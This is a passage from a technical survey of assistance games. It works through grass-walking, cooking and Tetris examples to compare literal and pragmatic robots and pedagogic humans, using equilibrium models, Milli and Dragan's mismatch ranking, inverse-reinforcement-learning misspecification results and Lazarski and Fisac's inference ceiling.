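The two motives can lead to different behaviour in the grass example. Suppose the robot will later run an errand and could take a shortcut over the grass. The shortcut gains 1 if grass is allowed and loses 2 if it isn't, so the literal robot takes it only when its belief that grass is allowed is above 2/3. If grass is allowed, a human who cares only about results will walk on it, because otherwise the robot will miss the shortcut. But if the errand goes nowhere near grass, teaching gains her nothing and she chooses at random again, while a human with the bonus would still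 walk on the grass. So if the robot sees her take the pavement, its belief that grass is allowed should fall to 0 if she has the bonus, but only to 1/3 if she cares only about results and knows the errand is away from grass.

*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) makes a similar distinction for speech, with the example of helping a friend to cross safely. A belief-oriented speaker picks the words that make the listener most likely to believe the truth. An action-oriented speaker picks the words most likely to make the listener take the best action. A combined speaker tries to give the listener beliefs that will lead to high rewards in general, and leaves the decision to the listener. The human in an assistance game cares about the robot's actions, but if the robot will face many different tasks, giving it accurate beliefs may be the best way to improve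 them.

### Stopping after a few levels

The series could continue, with a third human who teaches the pragmatic robot, a third robot that expects her to, and so on. One way to end this regress is to stop after a few levels. Studies cited in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) support this as a description of people, who typically reason one to three steps deep in strategic games.

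Stopping early can also be optimal. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot already form a joint optimum if two conditions hold when both are fully rational:

- For each goal, the pedagogic human's best actions are not among her best actions for any other goal.
- Those actions cost the team nothing, so it can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

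If the human's best actions are different for every goal, the robot knows the goal after seeing one of them. If these actions also lose no reward, the team gets as much reward as a fully informed team, and no pair of policies can do better. The grass example meets both conditions when the robot's errand includes the shortcut. Checking both conditions takes work proportional to |Θ| × |A^H| × |A^R|, so a game with 20 goals and 10 actions for each player needs about 2,000 evaluations. Lazarski and Fisac leave open what to do when one action is best for several goals and the robot learns only part of what it needs.

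Their pedagogic human assumes that the literal robot sometimes makes mistakes, which helps her choose between actions that would otherwise be equally good. Suppose the shortcut saves 10 instead of 1. A literal robot that never makes mistakes now takes it even when its belief that grass is allowed is 1/3, because the average gain is 10/3 − 4/3 = 2. A human who knows that grass is allowed gets the full benefit whichever way she walks, so she has no reason to teach. But a Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 takes the shortcut about 88% of the time after seeing her on the pavement and almost always after seeing her on the grass, so she has a reason to walk on the grass.

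### Reasoning to a fixed point

The other way to end the regress is to look for a pair of policies that another round of reasoning would not change, called a fixed point. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, used this idea to model a teacher who chooses examples d to convey a concept h:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h).

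The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right concept, and the learner interprets the examples knowing this. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1 throughout, so the teacher picks each example with probability proportional to how strongly the learner would then believe in the right concept.

One can often find a fixed point by starting with a simple teacher and applying the two equations in turn. In the grass example, the literal robot's belief that grass is allowed is 1 after grass and 1/3 after pavement. A teacher with α = 1 therefore takes the pavement a quarter of the time when grass is allowed. A learner who expects this teacher has a belief of 1/5 that grass is allowed after pavement. Further rounds lower this belief to 1/7, 1/9 and so on, approaching 0. The teacher's behaviour slowly converges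 to what the fully rational pedagogic human reached in one step.

The fixed point can explain behaviour that looks circular. In one of Shafto and colleagues' games, a teacher marks points to show a learner where a hidden rectangle is. A learner who expects two points in opposite corners should guess the smallest rectangle that contains both, and a teacher who expects that guess should mark opposite corners. Shafto and colleagues emphasize that people may reach this result without consciously working through each step.

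The equations usually have several solutions. If we ignore the harm of walking on forbidden grass, a teacher could walk on the grass 70% of the time when it is allowed and 30% of the time when it is forbidden. The learner's belief that grass is allowed would then be 0.7 after grass and 0.3 after pavement, which leads the teacher to choose those same percentages. Any other two percentages that add up to 100 also work, including 0% when grass is allowed and 100% when it is forbidden, in which case walking on the grass means that it is forbidden. Shafto and colleagues get a single solution by specifying how the teacher would choose examples before reasoning about the learner, generally at random from those that fit the concept.

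### The 2017 pragmatic–pedagogic equilibrium

Fisac and colleagues adapted this model to assistance games by having the human value the team's reward instead of the robot's belief. In their version, the robot acts first at each step, and the human sees its action before choosing hers. Let Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ) be the expected return from a pair of actions when the robot's belief is b and the goal is θ. Four equations define the equilibrium.

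1. The human is Boltzmann-rational, and the values she uses take account of what the robot will learn:

   π_H(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ)).

2. The robot knows this and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

   b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ).

3. The robot takes the action with the highest average return over the goals and the human's possible responses:

   π_R(s, b) = argmax_a^R Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_a^H π_H(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ).

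4. The value of the two actions is the reward now plus the discounted value of continuing from the new state and the new belief:

   Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ) = R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, a′^H, π_R(s′, b′); θ)].

The average in the last equation covers the next state s′ and the human's next action a′^H.

Here the belief update depends on the values the solver is computing, unlike in an assistance POMDP. An action's value depends on what the robot will believe afterwards, that belief depends on how likely the human was to take the action, and that likelihood depends on the action's value.

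A solver can still work backwards from the last step, where Q is just the immediate reward because no later belief matters. At each earlier step, the solver has already computed the value of every possible next belief, and it has to find a human policy and a belief update that are consistent with each other. The human also needs to know b. Fisac and colleagues assume she can compute it or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as part of the noise in her choices.

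### Conventions with nothing to choose between them

Fisac and colleagues point out that this equilibrium may not be unique. In their example, the human can press a red or a blue button, and the robot then picks up a red or a blue object. Suppose she is equally likely to want either object, and getting the right one is worth 1. Let p be the probability that she presses the button whose colour matches the object she wants. After a red press, the robot believes with probability p that she wants the red object.

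| Human's policy | Robot's response | p at β = 1 | p at β = 5 | Right object at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usually presses the matching colour | picks up the matching colour | 0.73 | 0.99 | 99% |
| usually presses the other colour | picks up the other colour | 0.27 | 0.01 | 99% |
| presses at random | picks up an object at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

Each row is consistent with the equations. If the robot picks up the matching colour, the matching button is worth 1 to her and the other 0, so the Boltzmann rule gives p = e^β / (e^β + 1). This is above 1/2, so the robot picks up the matching colour. The same argument works with the colours swapped. If she presses at random, the robot learns nothing, and if the robot then picks at random, she has no reason to prefer either button.

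The cooking game also has more than one convention. In the solution from Malik and colleagues, waiting signals a sandwich, but bread would do so just as well. If the robot starts with meat, a single plan can accept both signals:

| Human's first action | Robot's second action | Human's second action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| waits | adds bread | adds bread | sandwich |
| adds bread | waits | adds bread | sandwich |
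| adds tomatoes | adds tomatoes | adds bread | soup |

Both ways of signalling a sandwich take two steps and always succeed if neither player makes a mistake.

Reasoning level by level from the literal human leads to a human who signals a sandwich by adding bread, and no human in this series starts by waiting. Suppose the human sees the robot add meat before she makes her first move. A literal human who wants a sandwich then adds bread, and one who wants soup adds bread or tomatoes with equal probability. These are the same probabilities as in the grass example, so after seeing bread the literal robot gives soup a probability of 1/3. A pedagogic human who wants soup therefore adds tomatoes, and the pragmatic robot takes bread to mean a sandwich.

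The same method fails for the red and blue buttons. Pressing a button achieves nothing by itself, so the literal human picks one at random regardless of her goal, and the literal robot learns nothing from her choice. The pedagogic human then has no reason to prefer either button, and every later level repeats the random row of the table. The method can settle on a convention only if the literal human already behaves differently for different goals.

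### Focal points

Given the two buttons, most people would probably match the colours, although doing so earns no extra reward. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a solution that people choose because it stands out. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to account for focal points to work well with people. In Lazarski and Fisac's method, the literal human's behaviour determines what stands out. That is enough to choose bread in the cooking game, but the robot would need to know about colours to choose between the buttons.

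A robot's idea of what stands out may differ from a person's. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. The researchers gave more than 20 language models multiple-choice questions that an earlier study had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the task was to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People often agreed on answers with cultural meaning, while the models relied more on cues such as the order of the options.

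Longer reasoning did not improve the models' coordination, but asking them for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised it to human level or above. The main comparison used models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss families, which are well behind the best current models, so the size of the gap is out of date.

Another approach is to keep arbitrary conventions from forming during training. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to do this in cooperative games. The agent assumes that all past actions came from a fixed policy π₀ and that all future actions will come from the policy it is learning. If π₀ is random, the agent treats other players' past actions as carrying no hidden messages. Using the learned policy as the next π₀ adds one level of interpretation, and researchers can repeat this step to add more. Each level has a single solution,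 so agents trained separately should reach the same one.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) identifies a limit of such methods, which is that removing arbitrary conventions doesn't determine which option the players should choose when several are still symmetric. It proposes letting the players use shared attention, so that they can coordinate on something they are both attending to.

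### How much teaching gains in simulation

Simulations can measure how much a team gains when the human follows the model. Fisac and colleagues start with a human who wants soup and a robot that initially thinks she wants salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toast, but only the salad needs spinach. The human waits on her second turn. A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup and helps her make it. A literal robot that sees the same actions does not work out the recipe.

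They then compared two teams on games with four recipes, where the robot initially considered all four equally likely. One team was a literal human with a robot using standard IRL. The other was the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot from the equilibrium. They made the right dish this often:

| Human's reliability | Literal human and IRL robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
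| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| no mistakes | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 the human makes so many mistakes that teaching hardly helps. At β = 5, a pedagogic human who makes some mistakes does better than a literal human who makes none. However, the two teams differ in both the human and the robot, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

Malik and colleagues found a similar gap in their version of the cooking game with three ingredients. The joint optimum always produced the right dish, while the literal human and IRL robot failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes. To see what the human contributed, they fixed the number of recipes at four and paired each kind of human with four robots, trained on different models of her. Averaged over the robots, the success rates were:

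| Simulated human | No mistakes | Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|
| pedagogic | 94% | 91% |
| literal | 70% | 41% |

These averages include robots with the wrong model of the human, and her behaviour affected success more than the robot's model did. Mistakes lowered the success rate by only 3 percentage points when she was teaching, compared with 29 when she wasn't. In a follow-up, Malik and colleagues varied how often the human made mistakes and gave some of the simulated humans an extra reward for waiting, whether or not waiting helped. The teams with a pedagogic human still did much better.

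## What a wrong assumption about the human costs

In the simulations, whether the human taught mattered more than whether the robot modeled her correctly. But designers control only the robot, and they often can't tell which kind of human it will meet. Milli and Dragan therefore ask whether it is worse to treat a pedagogic human as literal or a literal human as pedagogic.

### The ranking and its proof

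Their answer covers every common-payoff game, meaning any game in which all players receive the same payoff. Let U(H, R) be the average payoff, in reward or in accuracy, when human H plays with robot R. As before, H₀ and H₁ are the literal and pedagogic humans, and R₀ and R₁ are the literal and pragmatic robots. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality follows from one premise:

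1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human. No other robot does better with her.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the pedagogic human is an improving response to the literal robot. She does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is a best response to the literal human.

The proof assumes only that the human's attempt to teach doesn't make things worse, so she can make any other mistakes. It also works for any two neighbouring levels of reasoning, with H_k and H_{k+1} in place of H₀ and H₁. It does not cover humans two levels up, who have learned to teach a pragmatic robot and might do badly with a literal one.

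### The grass example in numbers

In the grass example, suppose the robot watches the human walk once and then reports a number between 0 and 1 for whether grass is allowed. Its loss is the squared difference between that number and the truth, which is 1 if grass is allowed and 0 if not. Each robot's best response is therefore to report its probability that grass is allowed. Both robots report 1 if the human walks on grass. If the human walks on pavement, the literal robot reports 1/3 and the pragmatic robot reports 0.

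| Average loss | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1/18 | 0 |
| Literal human | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The pragmatic robot goes wrong only when grass is allowed and a literal human takes the pavement. It then has a loss of 1, and this happens a quarter of the time, so its average loss is 1/4 with a literal human and 0 with a pedagogic one. The literal robot has a loss of 1/9 whenever grass is forbidden, which adds 1/18 to its average loss with either human. With a pedagogic human, that is its only loss. With a literal human, it also has a loss of 4/9 in the quarter of cases where grass is allowed and she takes the pavement, which brings the average to 1/6. From best to worst, the average losses are 0, 1/18, 1/6 and 1/4, as the theorem requires.

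Milli and Dragan emphasize the comparison between the two mismatched pairs, here 1/18 against 1/4, but these pairs differ in both the human and the robot. The human's teaching accounts for 4/36 of the 7/36 gap, and the robot's choice of model accounts for only 3/36. A designer needs to compare the two robots with the same human.

### Worst case, regret and average

The ranking implies that the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's, because both robots do worst with the literal human and the literal robot does at least as well with her. No robot of any kind has a better worst case with these two humans, because none can do better than the literal robot when the human is literal.

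A designer might care more about regret, which here means how much the robot loses by assuming the wrong kind of human instead of the right one. The literal robot's regret is 1/18 − 0 = 1/18, and the pragmatic robot's is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. The literal robot's regret is smaller in this case, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

The order can change with the stakes. Suppose the payoff comes only from the robot's later errand, where the shortcut over the grass costs 2 if grass is forbidden. Each robot's regret then depends on what the shortcut gains if grass is allowed:

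| Gain from the shortcut | Literal robot's regret | Pragmatic robot's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1 | 3/2 |

When the gain is 1, neither robot takes the shortcut unless it has seen the human on the grass, so the choice of model makes no difference. When the gain is 5 or 10, the literal robot always takes the shortcut, because a 1/3 probability that grass is allowed is enough to justify it. With a pedagogic human, it therefore crosses forbidden grass half the time, for an average loss of 1. The pragmatic robot never does this, but it misses the shortcut when a literal human takes the pavement although grass is allowed. That mistake matters little when the gain is 5 and a lot when it is 10. The literal robot has the better worst case at both gains, but when the gain is 5 its regret is four times the pragmatic robot's.

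Which robot does better on average depends on the probability p that the human is pedagogic. With squared error, the two robots break even when

p · 1/18 = (1 − p) · 1/12,

which gives p = 3/5. The pragmatic robot is better on average if more than three in five of its users teach. For the errand, the break-even point is 1/5 when the shortcut gains 5 and 3/5 when it gains 10. In general, it is the pragmatic robot's regret divided by the sum of the two regrets.

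The theorem therefore supports the literal robot if the designer wants to limit the worst outcome, but not if the designer has good reason to expect the human to teach. Lazarski and Fisac argue that pragmatic robots have a different advantage because they respond more readily to the human's cues, whether or not she means to teach.

### Allowing for both kinds of human

The robot doesn't have to commit to either assumption. If it gives probability p to a pedagogic human, it expects someone who is allowed on the grass to take the pavement with probability (1 − p)/2. After seeing her on the pavement, its belief that grass is allowed is

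(1 − p) / (3 − p).

This belief is 1/3 when p is 0 and falls to 0 when p is 1. At the break-even point, where p is 3/5, the belief is 1/6 and the robot's average loss is 1/12, compared with 1/10 for both the literal and the pragmatic robot. If p is right, no other robot has a lower average loss after one walk.

A designer who doesn't know p can still limit the regret. A robot that reports about 0.18 after seeing the human on the pavement has a regret of about 0.017 with either kind of human, while the literal robot's regret can reach 0.056 and the pragmatic robot's 0.083. This compromise has a slightly higher worst-case loss than the literal robot, about 0.184 compared with 0.167.

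The robot can also learn whether the human is literal or pedagogic. If she takes the pavement one day and the grass the next, and the rule hasn't changed, she must be literal. A robot that is certain she is pedagogic can't explain this, because each of the two goals it considers rules out one of her walks. But if she takes the pavement every day because grass is forbidden, the robot learns nothing about her type, since both kinds of human would do the same.

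Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, developed this approach for robots in general. Their robot keeps a joint belief over the goal θ and the human's teaching strategy φ, and updates it by

b′(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) · π(a^H | s, θ, φ).

In one simulation, a robot sorts ten screws into short and long after a human points to a short one. One type of human usually points to a screw near the boundary between short and long, which is informative. The other picks a short screw at random. When the two types were equally common, the robot that learned each person's type made fewer errors than robots that assumed one type for everybody, and fewer than a robot that considered both types but never updated their probabilities.

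Losey and O'Malley then made 90% of the humans informative, while the robot still started with even odds that a person was informative. The robot that never updated these odds did worse than one that assumed everybody was informative. The robot that learned each person's type overcame its wrong starting odds and eventually performed like one that knew the type from the start.

A larger simulation used navigation tasks in which humans varied continuously in how much they favoured nearby high-reward or low-reward squares. Learning each human's strategy led to better navigation than assuming either extreme, even when some of the human's actions were completely random. Losey and O'Malley assume that a person's strategy stays the same and does not depend on what the robot does. They also acknowledge that a real person may use a strategy the robot does not consider.

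### When the premises fail

The second inequality fails if people who try to teach do worse than people who don't. Suppose a teacher tries to set a careful example by keeping to the pavement three times out of four even when grass is allowed. The literal robot's average loss rises from 1/6 with a literal human to 2/9 with her. A pragmatic robot that models her accurately has an average loss of 3/14 with her and about 0.17 with a literal human. Its worst case, 3/14, is slightly better than the literal robot's 2/9, so the theorem's practical conclusion no longer holds.

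The first inequality can fail if the pragmatic robot has the wrong model of how people teach. Suppose the robot expects a perfect teacher, but the real teacher walks on the grass only 70% of the time when that is allowed. She teaches better than a literal human, but the pragmatic robot's loss with her is 0.15, compared with about 0.12 for the literal robot. The pragmatic robot does better only if she walks on the grass more than 80% of the time. This problem may be realistic, since in Milli and Dragan's tests on human data the pragmatic robot had no advantage even with people who were trying to teach.

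The pragmatic robot is less sensitive to a wrong assumption about the human if it doesn't expect a perfect teacher. If it expects her to take the pavement a quarter of the time when grass is allowed, it reports 1/5 after seeing her there. Its loss is then 0.02 with a perfect teacher and 0.18 with a literal human, both close to the best possible. This fits the more optimistic conclusion of *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019), which analyses teachers and learners who choose and interpret examples probabilistically. It finds that such communication can tolerate differences in their assumptions, and that probabilistic reasoning balances efficient teaching against this tolerance. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) studies one such difference, where the teacher is wrong about the learner's initial beliefs.

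Both robots also need to compute best responses, which real planners only approximate. If each robot comes within ε of its best response, the first and third inequalities hold only to within ε. The literal robot's worst case could then be up to ε worse than the pragmatic robot's. In the serving example, QMDP earned 1 when the best policy earned 7, so planning errors can easily matter more than the choice of human model.

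### Better predictions can lead to worse inferences

One might try to fix the pragmatic robot by giving it a model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately. Milli and Dragan prove that this can make its inferences worse. Their example has two goals, three possible demonstrations and nine observations:

| Goal | First demonstration | Second demonstration | Third demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
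| θ₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| θ₂ | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another swaps the probabilities of the second and third demonstrations for θ₂, so it gives the second a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/3. The accurate model gives the observed demonstrations four times the probability that the other model does. But when each model is used with a prior of 1/2 for each goal to infer the goals from the demonstrations, the accurate one gives the nine true goals a combined probability of 1/8, and the inaccurate one gives them 4/27, which is higher. (The paper prints the second figure as 8/81, which would reverse the result, but the data give 4/27.)

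The accurate model does worse here because the prior is wrong. Six of the nine observations come from θ₂, and the second model's error happens to compensate for the wrong prior. With a prior of 1/3 for θ₁ and 2/3 for θ₂, the accurate model would do better.

Even with the right prior, a model can also predict actions badly but infer goals well. It might be wrong about which side of the lawn people prefer to walk on, and so predict their paths badly. If people with either goal have the same preference, this error doesn't affect what the robot infers about the goal. Designers should therefore test how well a model recovers goals, as well as how well it predicts actions.

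### How small errors can become large ones

The literal and pedagogic humans are only two of many possible models of the human. Research on inverse reinforcement learning examines more generally how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model is wrong.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) considers a robot that knows exactly how often a human takes each action and looks for a reward function that would produce those frequencies under its model of the human. If the model is Boltzmann-rational, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies as long as the real human takes every action at least sometimes and takes the optimal ones most often. To get the whole ranking of policies right, the model can be wrong only about β. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no errors.

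A pedagogic human can violate even the weaker condition, because she always chooses the grass when it is allowed, although the pavement is just as good. A robot that could consider any reward function and assumed she was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that she prefers grass to pavement. The robot in the grass example avoids this mistake only because liking grass is not one of the two goals it considers possible.

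A second paper by Skalse and Abate, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. For models in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 1 if the observed behaviour can differ even slightly from the model's predictions.

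Suppose β = 1 and grass is better than pavement by 0.02. The human then chooses grass 50.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% if grass is worse by 0.02. An error of one percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. The distance measure doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, so this reversal counts as the largest possible error. In an assistance game, acting on the reversed preference would lower the reward by only 0.02 per walk.

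Errors about the discount factor γ can do more damage. A reward function can include bonuses for entering a state and penalties for leaving it that cancel after discounting, so they don't affect behaviour. A robot therefore can't tell from behaviour whether the reward includes them. If it assumes a γ of 0.90 when the true value is 0.91, bonuses and penalties of 1,000 can leave a remainder of 10 at every step. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in γ, or in the robot's beliefs about what the human's actions will lead to, can produce a distance of at least 0.5.

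These results assume that almost any reward function is possible. In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate note that the negative results may not hold if the robot considers a smaller set of reward functions. For example, an error in γ does no harm if every possible reward function rewards only one particular state transition. In an assistance game, a short list of possible goals can therefore protect the robot from wrong assumptions about the human, provided the true goal is on the list.

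### When better models do help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, they first prove that a tiny error in the human model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward when actions are continuous. But the proof relies on changing the human's behaviour at exactly the actions in the robot's data and almost nowhere else, which they consider unlikely in practice.

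They then prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

(2/c) · E[D_KL(π* ‖ π̃)].

Here π* is the human's real policy, π̃ is the robot's model, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the model predicts her. The constant c describes how sharply the probability of an action peaks as the reward parameters vary. The bound requires this probability to have a single, sufficiently sharp peak for every action. Halving the divergence then halves the bound.

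The divergence becomes infinite if the human does something the model rules out. This helps explain the asymmetry in the grass example, although the bound is for continuous goals. When grass is allowed, the literal model assigns the pedagogic human's choice a probability of 1/2, for a divergence of log 2 (about 0.69). The pedagogic model assigns the pavement a probability of 0, but a literal human takes it half the time, so the divergence is infinite. The literal model is safer here because it allows for everything a pedagogic human might do.

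Hong and colleagues tested their bound in simulations where the human was short-sighted, misunderstood the effects of her actions or was still learning the task. They also built a model of real behaviour from ten people's attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. In each case, the inferred reward became more accurate as the robot's model came closer to the human's behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that the theorem measures error by the distance between parameters, which can be small even when two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders. They also criticize the theorem for requiring a single sharp peak, because Hong and colleagues did not establish how often this requirement holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where the requirement fails.

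Other studies suggest which mistakes are safer. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) considers robots that misjudge what a person is able to do. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates her abilities learns the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. The pattern is milder in the grass example, where the pragmatic robot infers too much from the pavement and the literal robot too little. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) likewise finds that some errors about a person's options do much more harm than others, and in the most extreme case the robot becomes confident of the opposite of the true reward. Designers may therefore be able to lean towards the safer errors.

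*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) looks at people who can choose between types of feedback, such as giving a demonstration or correcting the robot. Their choice can itself be informative, and in simulations, using this information helped when people chose well, but ignoring it was safer when they chose poorly.

A wrong model of the human can also do more harm than the human's own mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know how a simulated person is irrational with robots that assume the person is Boltzmann-rational. The wrong assumption hurt inference far more than the differences between types of irrationality did. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes she has noticed both will conclude that the larger one isn't worth much more to her.

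Recent work extends these questions to people who are still learning and to language models. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who gradually learns to act well. If the robot knows only that her average performance approaches the best possible, it can infer which action she prefers in each state, but not how she compares the other actions. Under stronger assumptions, such as that she becomes Boltzmann-rational, the robot can estimate her whole reward function. How accurate the estimate is depends on how often she visits each state.

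*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested whether language models change their interpretation to suit the speaker. When instructions left out details, the models could fill them in from context with one speaker, but doing so with the other often led to errors. Three models, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, filled in the details from context 89% to 98% of the time with the first speaker. With the second, Claude still did so 92% of the time, GPT 79% and Gemini 70%, even after feedback suggested that this was likely to be wrong. These models began with a pragmatic interpretation, and evidence of a literal speaker only partly changed it.

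## When a literal robot cannot be corrected

The literal robot ranks higher on payoff if the designer wants to limit the worst average outcome. Lazarski and Fisac defend the pragmatic robot for a different reason. In their example, a literal robot starts with the wrong idea of the goal, and the human has no move that makes it build what she wants, whereas she always has one with a pragmatic robot.

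Lazarski and Fisac call a robot corrigible if the human can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. In AI safety, the word usually means more broadly that people can correct a system or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a result about this broader kind of corrigibility for a simple assistance game with an off switch, as *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* recounts. Later work showed that the proof fails if a wrong model gives the robot the wrong probabilities. Lazarski and Fisac's results are only about steering the robot within a task.

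### The inference ceiling

In the example, a human and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes out of four blocks. The human places the first block and the robot puts another on top. Both shapes contain these two blocks, so the robot doesn't yet know which one the human wants. The human and then the robot each add one more block, either at the side or on top. The wide shape needs both of these blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The team earns 1 for each of these last two blocks that fits the human's shape and loses 1 for each that doesn't.

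The human doesn't care which way the shape faces, so all placements at the side count as one move. If each placement counted separately, a Boltzmann model would treat side blocks as more likely just because there are more places to put them.

A literal human who wants the wide shape adds a side block. One who wants the tall shape can add her block in either place, so she chooses the side half the time. Let q be the robot's initial belief in the wide shape. After it sees a side block, a literal robot's belief is

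q / (q + (1 − q)/2) = 2q / (1 + q).

This value is below 1 for any q below 1. The formula already assumes a human who never makes a mistake, so the robot can't exceed this value by assuming she is more rational. Lazarski and Fisac call it an inference ceiling. The pavement example had the same ceiling. Starting from even odds, the literal robot's belief that grass was forbidden rose only to 2/3.

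The general formula needs only a count of the literal human's best actions. Let n(θ) be the number of best actions for goal θ. After the robot sees one of them, its belief in θ approaches

b⁺(θ) = [b(θ) / n(θ)] / Σ_θ′ [b(θ′) / n(θ′)]

as the human it assumes becomes perfectly rational. The sum runs over all the goals for which the observed action is a best action. If there are at least two such goals that the robot considers possible, its belief in each stays below 1. If they also have equally many best actions, the robot learns nothing about which of them is the right one.

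In the building task, the ceiling determines what the robot does next. Suppose the human has added a side block and the robot now gives the wide shape probability p. The team's expected total for the last two blocks is 2p if the robot adds another side block and 2(1 − p) if it adds a top block. The robot therefore adds a side block only if p is at least 1/2, which requires q to be at least 1/3.

Now suppose q is 0.2 and the human wants the wide shape. The robot will complete the tall shape whatever she does. If she adds a side block, its belief that she wants the wide shape rises only to 1/3, so it puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot rules out the wide shape and adds a side block. Fisac and colleagues simulated a similar failure in 2017, in which a literal robot that expected salad never worked out that the human wanted soup.

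### One round of teaching

A pedagogic human asks how the literal robot would answer each move. Let x be the chance that it answers a side block with another side block, and y the chance that it answers a top block with another top block. Her moves are then worth:

| Human's move | Value if she wants the wide shape | Value if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| side | 2x | 2(1 − x) |
| top | −2y | 2(1 − y) |

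With q = 0.2 and a Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1, x is about 0.34 and y about 0.12. If she wants the wide shape, a side block is worth 0.68 and a top block −0.24. If she wants the tall shape, a side block is worth 1.32 and a top block 1.76. The two moves were equally good for a literal human who wanted the tall shape, but the pedagogic human prefers the top block because it leaves the robot less uncertain.

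A perfectly rational pedagogic human therefore adds a side block for the wide shape and a top block for the tall one. A pragmatic robot that expects this is certain of the goal after one move, for any q between 0 and 1. When q is below 1/3, the two robots respond as follows:

| Human's move | Literal robot adds | Result | Pragmatic robot adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| side | top | tall shape | side | wide shape |
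| top | side | tall shape | side | tall shape |

The pragmatic robot adds a side block in both cases, so the human's move alone decides the shape. A robot that ignored her and always added a side block would do just as well. The example therefore shows that a literal robot's inference can take control away from the human, but not that a robot has to infer her goal to restore that control.

### Why the imagined robot has to make mistakes

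As in the grass example with the larger shortcut, the teaching works only if the human imagines a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. If that robot were perfect and q were below 1/3, x and y would both be 0. Each move would be worth 0 to a human who wants the wide shape and 2 to one who wants the tall shape, so neither human would have a reason to teach.

When the imagined robot makes some mistakes, x is larger than y. After a side block, it still gives the wide shape some probability, so a second side block is a less serious mistake than a second top block would be after a top block. However, this difference fades quickly as the robot becomes more reliable. Lazarski and Fisac show that for large β_R, the imagined robot's β, the better move is ahead by only about

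2 · exp(−β_R · 2(1 − 3q)/(1 + q)).

A real human who makes mistakes may not act on such a small difference. With q = 0.2 and a human whose own β is 5, the formulas give these results:

| β_R | How often a human who wants the tall shape adds a top block | Pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape after a side block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.20 |

The literal robot's ceiling here is 0.33. In the last row, the pragmatic robot learns almost nothing and does worse than the literal robot at its ceiling. Teaching is also weaker when the imagined robot acts nearly at random, because it responds to both moves in much the same way.

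In theory, a perfectly rational human acts on any advantage, however small. But if q is below 1/3 and both the human and the robot she imagines become more reliable, she keeps teaching only if her β grows exponentially faster than the robot's. A designer who uses this method is therefore making a specific assumption about how people imagine a literal robot.

### Games that one round solves

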